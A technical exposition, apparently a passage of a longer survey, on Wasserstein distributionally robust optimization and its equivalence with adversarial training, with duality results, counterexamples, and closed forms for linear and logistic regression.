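The argument skips a step where it says "suppose". W_∞ is an infimum over couplings, so membership in the ball guarantees, for every k, a coupling whose longest move is at most ε + 1/k, but not necessarily one whose longest move is at most ε.

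With n examples, such a coupling always exists. We can describe a coupling by n functions h₁, …, hₙ, where hᵢ(z) is the fraction of the probability arriving at z that came from example i. These functions lie between 0 and 1, so by a standard compactness result, any sequence of them has a subsequence whose averages over every event converge. We apply this to a sequence of couplings in which the k-th moves nothing farther than ε + 1/k. For any δ > 0, all but finitely many of these couplings move nothing farther than ε + δ, so the limit of the subsequence doesn't either. Since this holds for every δ, the limit moves nothing farther than ε. The distance d must be measurable, but it need not be continuous or finite, so the argument still holds when examples with different labels are infinitely far apart.

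### The general theorem and a counterexample on the unit square

A continuous reference distribution has infinitely many origins, and the compactness argument then needs help from the data space. Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues assumes a Polish space, which means in effect a complete, separable metric space, and a transport cost c that is continuous and finite. If the loss is measurable and its ordinary expectation is not −∞, then

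sup { E_P[f(Z)] : some limit of couplings has largest cost at most ε } = E[ sup { f(z) : c(z, Ẑ) ≤ ε } ].

More precisely, the condition on the left is that the infimum over couplings of the largest cost, ignoring moves of total probability zero, is at most ε. Setting c = d gives the ∞-Wasserstein ball.

The proof again takes couplings with largest cost at most ε + 1/k. On a Polish space, each marginal has nearly all its probability on a compact set, so Prokhorov's theorem gives a subsequence that converges to a coupling with the same marginals. Zhang and colleagues then use the function min(1, max(0, c − ε)), which is continuous, bounded, and positive only where the cost exceeds ε. Its expectation under the k-th coupling is at most 1/k, so its expectation under the limit is zero. The limiting coupling therefore has largest cost at most ε, and the interchangeability principle completes the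 proof.

The argument still works if c is only lower semicontinuous. For each m, the pairs of points with cost at most ε + 1/m then form a closed set, and passing to the limit cannot reduce the probability of a closed set. This weaker condition matters because the theorem assumes a finite cost, which rules out an infinite cost for changing labels. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) use that label cost in *Adversarial flows* and note that it is lower semicontinuous.

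Some such condition is necessary. Zhang and colleagues construct a counterexample on the unit square, with P̂ uniform on the left edge and a loss of 1 on the right edge and 0 everywhere else. The transport cost is 0 for staying put, 101 plus the horizontal distance for a purely horizontal move, and 100 plus the horizontal and vertical distances for any move that changes the height. Crossing from the left edge to the right therefore has a cost of 102 if the height stays the same and 101 + h if it changes by h.

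Let P be the uniform distribution on the right edge. Suppose the left edge is divided into an even number of intervals of length h, and the two intervals in each neighbouring pair swap heights as they move to the right edge. The resulting distribution is exactly P, and every point moves at a transport cost of 101 + h. Making h smaller brings the largest cost arbitrarily close to 101, so P belongs to the ball of radius 101 and the worst-case risk is 1. But no point on the left edge can reach the right edge at a cost of 101 or less, so every within-radius maximum is 0 and the fixed-radius risk is also 0.

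This cost satisfies the triangle inequality because every two distinct points are between 100 and 102 apart. It fails the theorem's conditions because it jumps from just above 101 to 102 as h reaches zero. Measuring closeness by the cost itself would remove the jump, but the space would then not be separable, because uncountably many points would all lie at least 100 from one another. No ordinary norm on images or measurements behaves like this.

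### Why a price on the longest move leaves a gap

The general duality proof relied on worst-case risk being concave in the budget, but R_∞ need not be concave in ε. This is because mixing two couplings averages their expected transport costs, while the longest move in the mixture is the longer of their two longest moves.

The four examples from the classification section, at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from their error regions, show the effect. The fixed-radius error rate is the share of examples with distance at most ε, a staircase that rises by ¼ at each of the four distances. At ε = 0.3 it is 0.5. Suppose we replace the limit on the longest move with a price λ on W_∞. The best bound of this kind is then

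min over λ ≥ 0 of [ 0.3λ + sup over r ≥ 0 of { A(r) − λr } ] = 0.625,

attained at λ = 1.25. Straight lines above a staircase can't follow its steps, so the gap of 0.125 remains however well we choose the price.

Because of the staircase, "at most ε" and "less than ε" can give different error rates. At ε = 0.1 the error rate is 0.25 under the first rule and 0 under the second. For finite p the two rules give the same worst-case risk at every positive budget, because a finite concave function is continuous there. Zhang and colleagues prove a separate version of their result for the strict rule. This version requires interchangeability but no limiting coupling, since an infimum below ε guarantees a coupling with every move shorter than ε.

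### Putting the radius into the transport cost

Another choice of transport cost makes adversarial training the exact dual. Define

c_ε(z, ẑ) = 0 if d(z, ẑ) ≤ ε, and ∞ otherwise.

Moves within the radius are free and longer ones are impossible. For any λ > 0, the penalized adversarial loss is

φ_λ(zᵢ) = sup over z of [ f(z) − λc_ε(z, zᵢ) ] = sup { f(z) : d(z, zᵢ) ≤ ε },

because a forbidden move has an infinite penalty at any positive price. At λ = 0 the formula needs the convention that zero times infinity is infinity, which Zhang and colleagues adopt. The general dual now gives, for every ρ > 0,

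R(ρ) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λρ + A(ε) ] = A(ε).

The minimum is at λ = 0, so the multiplier drops out. This is consistent with λ being the slope of worst-case risk in the budget: each move has cost zero or infinity, so a larger budget allows no new moves. The equality also holds at ρ = 0, because any coupling with finite expected cost has cost zero. The staircase in ε doesn't affect the result, because the radius is now part of the cost and the theorem only needs concavity in ρ.

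Of the four duality theorems compared earlier, only the one by Zhang and colleagues covers this cost as stated. For a finite training set, the two inequalities above prove the same result without any of these theorems.

Under the cost c_ε, the penalty and constraint versions of the problem also coincide. *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2023) studies a game in which the adversary incurs a transport penalty, with any lower semicontinuous cost between zero and infinity. The paper describes the game as a distributionally robust version of adversarial training with a penalty in place of a constraint. If the cost is c_ε, fixing λ, as in the method of Sinha and colleagues, gives fixed-radius adversarial training at every positive λ.

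Under c_ε, the transport cost of P is zero if some coupling moves nothing farther than ε, and infinite otherwise, so the ambiguity set contains exactly the distributions that have such a coupling. The ∞-Wasserstein ball contains these and may also contain others, at distance exactly ε, whose couplings only approach the radius. The two sets are equal if and only if every P with W_∞(P, P̂) = ε has a coupling that attains this distance. This condition holds when the training set is finite, or when d is lower semicontinuous on a Polish space. It fails on the unit square with radius 101, where the zero-or-infinite cost gives a worst-case risk of 0, which equals the fixed-radius risk, while the ∞-Wasserstein ball gives 1.

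### A lower bound for every finite p

For a given pair of distributions, W_p never decreases as p grows, so at a common radius the balls shrink. Hence

A(ε) = R_∞(ε) ≤ R_p(ε) ≤ R_1(ε) for 1 ≤ p < ∞.

*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) proves directly that A(ε) ≤ R_p(ε). As in the earlier argument for classification error, the inequality holds because moving each point by at most ε never exceeds the budget ε^p.

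Whether the inequality is strict depends on the loss. Suppose the loss is z², half the probability is at 0 and half at 1, and the radius is 0.5.

| Ball | Move from 0 | Move from 1 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | no worst case | no worst case | infinite |
| W₂ | 0 | 0.71 | 1.46 |
| W₄ | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1.30 |
| W_∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Under W₂, the adversary uses the whole budget to move the example at 1, where the loss is already rising. In W_p with a larger p, longer moves use relatively more of the budget, so the moves become more equal. Under W_∞, the adversary can move every example by up to 0.5, and it moves each by the full amount. If the example at 1 were the only one, W₂ and W_∞ would give the same risk, (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25, because the adversary could not shift any of the budget between examples.

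For some losses, the choice of p doesn't affect the worst case. Zhang and colleagues show this for the mean absolute deviation of a portfolio's loss around its median. For every p from 1 to ∞, the worst-case deviation over a W_p ball exceeds the value under the distribution at the ball's center by the radius times the dual norm of the portfolio weights.

Staib and Jegelka built a training method around the shared allowance. It stores an allowance for each example, initially ε, and the attack redistributes the total within each batch. This maintains the constraint without a λ to tune. They tried p = 2, 3, 4 and 7 on MNIST digits, measuring perturbations by the largest change in a pixel. As p grew, the learned allowances clustered around ε = 0.1, and test error approached that of training with the one-step fast gradient sign attack.

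Staib and Jegelka also tested the models under an iterated sign attack at a range of radii. Their iterative W₂ method had lower error than the method of Sinha and colleagues, but fixed-radius training with the iterated attack had the lowest error. They suggest that their attacks may have fallen short of the optimum, or that the W₂ model may have higher loss under fixed-radius attacks because it is trained to resist a stronger adversary. The ordering of the risks supports the second explanation, because exact W₂ training minimizes an upper bound on A(ε) and so can't achieve a lower A(ε) on the training set than minimizing A(ε) itself. The experiment can't distinguish between the explanations, because it used one small data set and inexact attacks throughout.

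### From a min-max objective to a ball of distributions

Mądry and colleagues state their min-max objective without a ball of distributions. Staib and Jegelka trace the robust-optimization view behind it to a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban. In a 2017 NeurIPS workshop paper, they identified the objective as the p = ∞ case of the Wasserstein problem. To justify the equality, they argue only that no point may move more than ε and that there is no reason to split a point's probability. This is a brief version of the conditioning argument, and it assumes that a limiting coupling exists.

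Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, list later versions of the result by Khim and Loh (2018), Pydi and Jog (2021), Regniez and colleagues (2022), Bennouna and colleagues (2023) and Frank and Niles-Weed (2024). *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) calls adversarial training "actually equivalent" to the ∞-Wasserstein problem and uses the equivalence to defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training set. If the poisoned distribution is within ε of the clean one in W_∞, then by symmetry the clean one is within ε of the poisoned one. Adversarial training on the poisoned data therefore minimizes an upper bound on the ordinary risk on clean data.

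Weigand and colleagues studied the attack rather than the objective. They treat the fast gradient sign method as one large step along a path through the data space, and the iterated version as many small ones. As the step size goes to zero, a subsequence of the iterated attacks converges to what they call an ∞-curve of maximal slope, which has speed at most one and raises the loss as fast as that limit allows. Their theorem for the projected attack applies when distance is the largest change in any coordinate and the loss is differentiable with a Lipschitz gradient. Convergence is guaranteed only for a subsequence because the curve may not be unique. For example, if the loss depends on only one coordinate, moving along that coordinate and moving diagonally raise it equally fast.

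### What the equivalence covers

For a finite training set, A(ε) = R_∞(ε) at every setting of the model's parameters, so minimizing either one selects the same models. The argument doesn't require swapping the order of minimization and maximization. Adversarial training with the exact objective is therefore distributionally robust optimization.

A Wasserstein ball around the training data is useful partly because it may contain the population the data came from. Staib and Jegelka combine this idea with the triangle inequality. If the population is within ε₁ of the training data, training at radius ε₁ + ε₂ also controls attacks of size ε₂ on the population. For finite p, under mild moment conditions, ε₁ shrinks as the sample grows, but it may not for p = ∞, the case that corresponds to standard adversarial training.

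Suppose the population has half its probability at 0 and half at 10, and a sample of 101 points has 50 at 0 and 51 at 10. The W₁ distance between them is about 0.05, but the W_∞ distance is 10, because about 0.5% of the probability has to move from 0 to 10. An odd-sized sample can never split evenly, so the W_∞ distance stays at 10 however large the sample is. At ordinary radii, then, the W_∞ ball around the sample that corresponds to adversarial training will often exclude the population.

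Selvi and colleagues raise the same objection to relying on a larger perturbation radius. They cite evidence that adversarially trained models overfit more than ordinary ones, and argue that the radii needed for a meaningful guarantee in W_∞ are typically too large. For logistic regression, they keep the fixed-radius attack and add a W₁ ball to allow for sampling error. The adversary may choose any distribution within a given W₁ distance of some distribution in the ∞-Wasserstein ball, and for this model the training problem remains convex.

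The equivalence also concerns exact maxima, which PGD may not find. For example, a single data point might sit at z = 0, with loss 1 + 0.3z − z³ and ε = 1. The slope at 0 is positive, so the one-step sign attack jumps to z = 1, where the loss is 0.3, the lowest value in the interval. PGD with small steps from 0 climbs to a local maximum near z = 0.32, where the loss is about 1.06, but the true maximum is 1.7, at z = −1. Because this loss is smooth, the convergence theorem of Weigand and colleagues applies, and their limiting curve leads to the same local maximum. A random starting point would lead PGD to the true maximum about a third of the time.

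Each point PGD returns lies within ε of its example, so the points form a distribution in the ∞-Wasserstein ball. The model trains against that distribution even if it is not the worst one in the ball. In this example, the training procedure would compute a loss of 1.06, but the worst-case loss it is supposed to minimize is 1.7.

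## Linear regression: from the square-root Lasso to adversarial regression

In linear regression, a formula gives the worst perturbation of an example, so we can compare the Wasserstein dual with adversarial training without any error from the attack.

Let β be the coefficients, rᵢ = βᵀxᵢ − yᵢ the residual of example i, and rᵢ² its loss. The adversary may move the input xᵢ anywhere, at a transport cost equal to the p-th power of the distance in some norm, but may not change yᵢ. Let b = ‖β‖_* be the dual norm of the coefficients, the most a move of length one can change a prediction. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, b is the sum of the absolute coefficients. If distance is Euclidean, b is the Euclidean length of β.

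Stefansson and colleagues prove that, for every p from 2 to ∞,

R_p(δ) = max of (1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢb)² over t₁, …, tₙ ≥ 0 with (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ^p ≤ δ^p.

For p = ∞, no tᵢ can exceed δ. Worst-case risk is thus an adversarial regression in which each example i has its own perturbation radius tᵢ, and all the radii share one budget. The worst-case radii depend on the residuals, so they change as β changes during training.

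### From the dual to one radius per example

The proof starts from the general dual. Since the labels stay fixed, the penalized adversarial loss of example i is

φ_λ(zᵢ) = sup over u of [ (rᵢ + βᵀu)² − λ‖u‖^p ].

The penalty depends only on the length t of the move u. Among moves of length t, βᵀu takes every value from −tb to tb, and the adversary does best at the end of this range that has the same sign as the residual. The search over d coordinates becomes a search over one number:

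φ_λ(zᵢ) = sup over t ≥ 0 of [ (|rᵢ| + tb)² − λt^p ].

The next step replaces t by the transport cost ν = t^p. The attacked loss is then

rᵢ² + 2|rᵢ|b ν^(1/p) + b² ν^(2/p).

When p is at least 2, neither exponent exceeds 1, so this is a concave function of ν. The budget constraint is linear because it limits the average of the νᵢ to δ^p. Choosing the radii is therefore a concave maximization with a single linear constraint. For δ > 0, setting every νᵢ to 0 satisfies that constraint strictly, so Slater's condition holds and this finite problem has no duality gap. Its dual attaches a multiplier λ to the budget and splits into the one-dimensional searches above. The search over distributions has the same dual and also has no gap, so the two problems have equal values. For p = ∞, the formula follows from the equality between fixed-radius risk and ∞-Wasserstein risk.

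Concavity also means that the adversary never needs to split an example's probability between a short move and a long one. Splitting gives an average of two values of a concave function, which can't exceed the function's value at the average cost. In classification, the loss jumps from 0 to 1, and the adversary often does have to split the last example it moves. According to Stefansson and colleagues, a 2019 tutorial had already shown that the best choice of radii gives a lower bound on worst-case risk, but without an explicit condition for when the two are equal.

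### Closed forms at p = ∞ and p = 2

For p = ∞, every radius is δ, and the risk is

R_∞(δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + δb)².

This is the objective of adversarial linear regression. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) derives it directly from the fixed-radius problem. The objective is convex in β and no longer contains an inner maximization.

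For p = 2, we can treat the absolute residuals and the radii as two vectors of length n. The budget limits the Euclidean length of the radius vector to √n δ. By the triangle inequality, the length of the sum |r| + bt is at most the length of |r| plus b√n δ, with equality when the radii are proportional to the absolute residuals. Squaring and dividing by n gives

R₂(δ) = ( √((1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ²) + δb )².

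Minimizing the square of a non-negative quantity also minimizes the quantity itself, so training minimizes the root mean squared residual plus δb. If distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, this is the square-root Lasso, which Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang introduced in 2011, and the Wasserstein radius is its regularization weight. The ordinary Lasso adds the same penalty, a multiple of the sum of the absolute coefficients, to the mean squared residual instead of its root. Stefansson and colleagues credit the equivalence between Wasserstein robust regression and the square-root Lasso to *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016). Mehrabi and colleagues prove the version with Euclidean distance for the population rather than the training sample, and use it to trace the best achievable trade-offs between ordinary and worst-case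 risk.

The dual gives the same radii. When the dual variable λ exceeds b², the attack on example i has length b|rᵢ|/(λ − b²), so the radii are proportional to the absolute residuals. Fixing λ instead of δ, as WRM does, would make the objective the mean squared residual times λ/(λ − b²). The norm of the coefficients would then scale the mean squared residual instead of adding to its square root.

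When expanded, the two closed forms both contain the ordinary risk and the term δ²b², and they differ only in the middle term. That term is 2δb times the mean absolute residual for p = ∞ and 2δb times the root mean squared residual for p = 2. The p = 2 term is never smaller, and the two are equal only when all residuals have the same absolute value.

### Residuals of 1 and 3

Suppose two examples have residuals 1 and 3, with b = 1 and δ = 1. The ordinary risk is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. With equal radii of 1, the residuals grow to 2 and 4, and the worst-case risk is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. For p = 2, the worst-case risk is (√5 + 1)², or about 10.47.

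| p | Radius for residual 1 | Radius for residual 3 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 10.47 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 10.13 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Pooling shifts budget to the larger residual because a squared loss rises faster where it is already high. A small extra move raises the attacked loss in proportion to |rᵢ| + tᵢb. Most of the budget therefore goes to the examples that the model already fits worst, whereas a classification adversary with a shared budget starts with the examples that need the smallest move to be misclassified. In this example, pooling adds less than 5 per cent to the risk, even at p = 2.

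For p below 2, worst-case risk is infinite unless β = 0, because the squared loss grows faster than the transport cost, as in the earlier case of a quadratic loss with linear cost. The per-example formula also fails, because ν^(2/p) is convex and splitting an example raises the risk. With p = 1, the formula would assign both units of distance to the larger residual and give (1 + 25)/2 = 13 instead of infinity. With any positive radius, training would have to set every coefficient to zero.

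### Radii too small or too large to matter

With fewer examples than features, many coefficient vectors usually fit the training data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial regression still does so at small radii. Provided that the rows of the data matrix X are linearly independent, its solution is the exact fit with the smallest dual norm if and only if δ is below a threshold. Stefansson and colleagues extend this to all p from 2 to ∞. To compute the threshold, let α maximize αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1, and if several vectors do, take the one for which the norm in the formula is smallest. The threshold is

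1/(n‖α‖_∞) for p > 2, and 1/(√n‖α‖₂) for p = 2.

The expansion above shows why a small positive radius leaves the fit exact. Near an exact fit, small residuals raise the risk by about 2δb times their mean absolute size. Allowing them lets the norm b shrink, but this reduces only the term δ²b², which has an extra factor of δ. For small enough δ, this reduction is too small to offset the increase from the residuals.

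It also explains why the threshold is the same for every p above 2. For these p, as for p = ∞, equal radii are the only optimal choice when all residuals are zero. For p = 2, every division of the budget gives the same risk at an exact fit, so the adversary can concentrate the budget on whichever residuals become nonzero first. Residuals therefore add more to the risk than they do for p above 2, and the threshold is at least as high and usually higher.

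A model that fits noisy data exactly can still withstand attack if b is small. Since R_∞ is at most R₂, an attack of radius ε raises the root mean squared error of any linear model by at most εb, on new data as well as on the training set. Ribeiro and colleagues state this bound for exact fits of smallest norm and warn that it weakens if the training norm differs from the attacker's. For example, the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length can have a sum of absolute coefficients up to √d times that length, which makes it vulnerable to attacks that change every coordinate slightly.

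At the other extreme, a large radius makes β = 0 optimal. The condition is

δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / (n^(1/p)‖y‖_q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

If the only feature equals 1 in both examples and the labels are 1 and 3, the residuals at β = 0 have the same sizes as before. The threshold is about 0.89 for p = 2 and 1 for p = ∞. The W₂ adversary is stronger, so training against it sets the coefficient to zero at a smaller radius.

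Between the extremes, adversarial regression behaves much like older shrinkage methods. Ribeiro and colleagues compared them on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. As the radius grew, training against largest-coordinate attacks gave coefficients that followed almost the same paths as the Lasso's, including exact zeros. Training against Euclidean attacks resembled ridge regression, which penalizes the squared Euclidean length of β, except that ridge never sets all the coefficients to zero at a finite penalty. They prove that adversarial regression is equivalent to the Lasso and to ridge only under extra conditions, such as features distributed symmetrically around zero, and for a suitable choice of radius.

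### Setting the radius without knowing the noise

In the standard theory for the Lasso, the regularization weight depends on the noise variance, which is usually unknown. The square-root Lasso removes this dependence, and Ribeiro and colleagues showed that adversarial regression does too. Stefansson and colleagues proved the same for every p from 2 to ∞.

They assume that yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ° + eᵢ, where β° is the true coefficient vector and eᵢ is noise. The error they bound is the average squared difference between the fitted and true predictions at the training inputs, (1/n)‖X(β̂ − β°)‖₂². Suppose that

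δ > 2‖Xᵀe‖ / (n^(1/p)‖e‖_q).

The error is then at most

6δ‖β°‖_* ‖e‖_q/n^(1/q) + 2δ²‖β°‖_*².

Doubling the noise doubles the numerator and the denominator in the condition on δ, so the required radius does not change. The error bound still grows with the noise.

To turn this into a rate, suppose that the noise is Gaussian, that no entry of X exceeds M in size, and that the largest coordinate change measures distance. The radius

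δ = KM√(log(d/γ)/n), with K > 2√π,

meets the condition with high probability once n is large enough, and the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bound holds with probability above 1 − 4γ. For ten features between −1 and 1, 10,000 examples and γ = 0.01, this radius is just above 0.093.

A faster rate of 1/n also requires the true β° to have only s nonzero entries and X to satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition. The condition applies to every change v in the coefficients whose absolute entries outside some set of s coefficients add up to at most three times those inside it. Each such change must alter the predictions by at least a fixed proportion of its size: ‖Xv‖₂/√n ≥ κ‖v‖₂, with the same κ > 0 for all n. Two features that become nearly identical as the data grow violate the condition, because raising one coefficient and lowering the other barely changes any prediction. Under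 these assumptions, the error is of order δ², with a constant that contains s²/κ². The proof bounds the sum of s absolute entries by s times their Euclidean length. The bound also holds with √s in place of s, which would reduce the s² in the constant to s.

General theorems about Wasserstein learning give weaker results here. Stefansson and colleagues report that the bound in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) shrinks like n^(−1/(2p)), a rate that slows as p grows, and that its faster version excludes squared loss. Other general bounds require a Lipschitz loss or a bounded data space. But Stefansson and colleagues' own rates cover only accuracy on unperturbed training inputs, not error under attack or on new inputs. Because these rates are upper bounds, they also can't show that one value of p is better than another.

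*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* compares a radius chosen by theory for p = 2 with one chosen by cross-validation, on sparse regression with 600 features. The table gives mean squared error on test data.

| Training examples | Radius from theory | Radius from cross-validation | Ordinary least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 109.5 | 104.5 | none |
| 700 | 103.2 | 99.9 | 699.1 |
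| 3,500 | 96.4 | 98.6 | 102.0 |

The theoretical choice was somewhat worse on the two smaller samples and slightly better on the largest. Both choices were far better than no regularization when there were barely more examples than features.

### Solving the problem, and the simulations

For p strictly between 2 and ∞, the best radii have no closed form, but a one-dimensional search over λ finds them. Stefansson and colleagues build a training method around this for the largest-coordinate norm:

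1. With β fixed, compute the best radii tᵢ.
2. Give each example the weight (|rᵢ| + tᵢb)/|rᵢ|, and each coefficient a quadratic penalty that is stronger the smaller the coefficient is.
3. Solve the resulting weighted ridge regression for a new β, and repeat.

In practice, the method smooths the residuals and coefficients slightly to avoid dividing by zero. With residuals of 1 and 3, the weights are 2 and 1.33 for p = ∞, but both are 1.45 for p = 2. Fixed-radius training thus gives the well-fitted example more relative weight in the next fit than ordinary least squares does, while the square-root Lasso keeps the weights equal. On the simulated data, the method reached nearly the same solutions as a general saddle-point solver. It was several orders of magnitude faster for p = 2 and p = ∞ and slightly faster for p = 3 and p = 6.

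The simulations used these same four values of p. In the first, ten independent features were uniform between −1 and 1, five true coefficients were 3 and the rest 0, and the noise had standard deviation 0.5. The error fell like 1/n for every p. In the second, two features had a correlation of 1 − 3/√n, which approaches 1 as the sample grows and breaks the restricted eigenvalue condition, and the error fell only like 1/√n. A third set of runs, with 30 examples and 60 features, produced exact fits and zero solutions where the two thresholds predicted them. Stefansson and colleagues designed the data to match the theorems, so the runs confirm the mathematics more than they show how the method performs on real data. They found that the choice of p made little difference to the error, and they leave open whether there are problems where it matters.

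### Losses with bounded slope and an exact norm penalty

At p = 1, squared loss gives infinite risk, but losses that grow at most linearly do not. Let the loss be h(r) for a residual r, and suppose that h is convex and never steeper than G. The absolute loss is an example, with G = 1. Moving an example by t changes its residual by at most tb, so it raises the loss by at most Gtb, at a penalty of λt. If λ is at least Gb, the adversary gains nothing by moving, and φ_λ is the ordinary loss. Now take G to be the smallest such slope limit. A convex loss comes arbitrarily close to this slope far out in at least one direction, so if λ is below Gb, a long enough move gains as much as the adversary likes and φ_λ is infinite. The best price is therefore exactly Gb, and the dual becomes

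R₁(δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(rᵢ) + δG‖β‖_*.

The multiplier has disappeared, and what remains is ordinary training with a norm penalty.

Mehrabi and colleagues state that this equality holds when the loss is Lipschitz and its derivative converges at infinity. The argument above also requires that limit to match the steepest slope. The ramp loss from the classification section does not meet this requirement, because it is flat far from the boundary. Its worst-case risk cannot exceed 1, while the penalty δG‖β‖_* grows without limit. For such losses the penalized objective is still an upper bound on the worst-case risk, since the first half of the argument does not use convexity.

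With fixed labels, the same reasoning covers linear classifiers whose loss depends on the margin yβᵀx, such as the hinge and logistic losses. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that, because y = ±1, moving x by some distance moves the product yx by the same distance, so the Wasserstein ball around the examples becomes a ball of the same radius around the products. If labels may change at a finite transport cost, logistic regression has a different dual.

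An exact penalty at p = 1 doesn't make the method equivalent to adversarial training. For a single example with margin 1 and δ = b = 1, the ordinary logistic loss is 0.31. A fixed-radius attack lowers the margin to 0 and raises the loss to 0.69, but the p = 1 risk is 1.31. No distribution attains that value, but the adversary can approach it by moving ever smaller amounts of probability ever farther away, to where the logistic loss is almost linear. For absolute loss, by contrast, moving every example by δ already raises the average loss by δb, so the risk is the same for every p from 1 to ∞.

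All these closed forms assume that the prediction is linear and that inputs can move without limit. If each feature must stay within a range, as pixel values do, the adversary has fewer moves and the formulas become upper bounds. For a broader class of losses, Gao and Chen (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, show only that worst-case risk is asymptotically equivalent to average loss plus a penalty on the norm of the loss gradient. The use of such penalties for neural networks rests on this approximation. In linear regression with p = 2, the gradient penalty is 2δb times the root mean squared residual, which omits the δ²b² term in the exact risk. With residuals of 1 and 3 and b = 1, the approximation gives 5.447 at δ = 0.1 and 9.47 at δ = 1, while the exact risks are 5.457 and 10.47.

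## Labels and other quantities held fixed: how costs and marginal constraints change the dual

The closed forms for regression and classification assume that changing a label has infinite transport cost. With other cost functions, the adversary can change labels at finite cost, or change a protected attribute such as gender at zero cost. The trainer can also constrain the moved distribution as a whole, which adds variables to the dual.

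### Logistic regression with a price on label changes

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, use labels y = ±1 and the transport cost

c = ‖x − x̂‖ if the label stays the same, and ‖x − x̂‖ + κ if it changes.

The limit applies to the average of this cost, so p = 1. The logistic loss of an example with margin m = yβᵀx is L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

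At price λ, an attacker on example i can keep the label or flip it. If the label stays, only the input can move. As in the earlier case of losses with bounded slope, moving the input gains nothing when λ is at least ‖β‖_* and gains without limit when λ is smaller. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove this by writing the logistic loss as the upper envelope of infinitely many linear functions. For each linear function, the best move is either no move or an infinitely long one. If the attacker flips the label, the margin changes sign and the penalty is λκ, and after that the same argument applies to the input. The penalized adversarial loss is therefore the larger of L(mᵢ) and L(−mᵢ) − λκ, and training solves

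minimize λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ over β, λ and s₁, …, sₙ

subject to sᵢ ≥ L(mᵢ), sᵢ ≥ L(−mᵢ) − λκ, and λ ≥ ‖β‖_*.

Each example has two constraints, one for each label the attacker might choose. The problem is convex. With 1,000 examples, a general solver took 9.2 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds for ordinary regularized logistic regression. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) develops a specialized method for solving this problem.

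Since L(−m) = L(m) + m, the objective for a given λ ≥ ‖β‖_* is also

λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ L(mᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, mᵢ − λκ).

When κ is infinite, the last sum vanishes and the best λ is ‖β‖_*, which gives the norm penalty found earlier for fixed labels. When κ is finite, an example's contribution falls as its margin grows to λκ, then rises again. The objective therefore discourages very confident predictions, because the label might be wrong.

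### One example with margin 2

Suppose there is one training example, with margin 2, and let ‖β‖_* = 1 and ρ = 0.1. The ordinary loss is L(2) = 0.127. With the label fixed, λ = 1 and the worst-case risk is 0.127 + 0.1 = 0.227.

With κ = 1, the dual problem is to minimize 0.1λ + 0.127 + max(0, 2 − λ) over λ ≥ 1. The minimum is at λ = 2, where the worst-case risk is 0.327. The adversary attains this risk by flipping the labels on a tenth of the probability mass, which uses the whole budget and raises the expected loss by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

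| Price κ of a label change | Multiplier λ | Probability with a flipped label | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.227 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.327 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.527 |

Flipping a label raises the loss by mᵢ/κ per unit of budget, while moving the input raises it by at most ‖β‖_*. The adversary gains more by flipping when κ is less than mᵢ/‖β‖_*, the example's distance from the decision boundary. It flips the labels of the examples with the largest margins first, whereas an adversary that maximizes classification error by moving inputs starts with the smallest margins. No margin exceeds ‖β‖_* times the length of the input, so once κ is at least the length of the longest training input, the dual is the same as with κ = ∞.

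*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) calls the slope of worst-case risk at zero budget the worst-case sensitivity. For fixed labels and Euclidean distance, it equals the length of the coefficient vector from ordinary logistic regression. In the example above, allowing label flips at κ = 1 doubles this sensitivity.

### Evidence for a finite label price

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared κ = 1 with κ = ∞ on three small data sets and three pairs of handwritten digits. Setting κ = 1 gave higher average accuracy on all six, by 0.3 to 1 percentage point. On the three small data sets, the gains were less than half the standard deviation across the 100 trials. The average of the worst test losses improved more, for instance from 1.35 to 0.84 when distinguishing 5s from 6s.

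They also compared the two values of κ at equal budgets on one of the small data sets, and κ = 1 did better whenever the budget was small enough. They attribute this to label uncertainty. Another possible reason is that the ball with κ = 1 is larger at any given budget, so the model is regularized more. Testing with deliberately corrupted labels would help distinguish the two explanations, but the experiments don't include this.

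A finite κ also matters for guarantees that rely on the ball containing the population. Under an infinite κ, every distribution in the ball has the same label proportions as the sample. If these differ at all from the population's, the ball excludes the population at every radius. With a finite κ, correcting an error of half a percentage point uses only 0.005κ of the budget. For light-tailed data, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a radius at which the ball contains the population with a chosen probability. For a large sample of n points with d features, this radius shrinks only like n^(−1/d).

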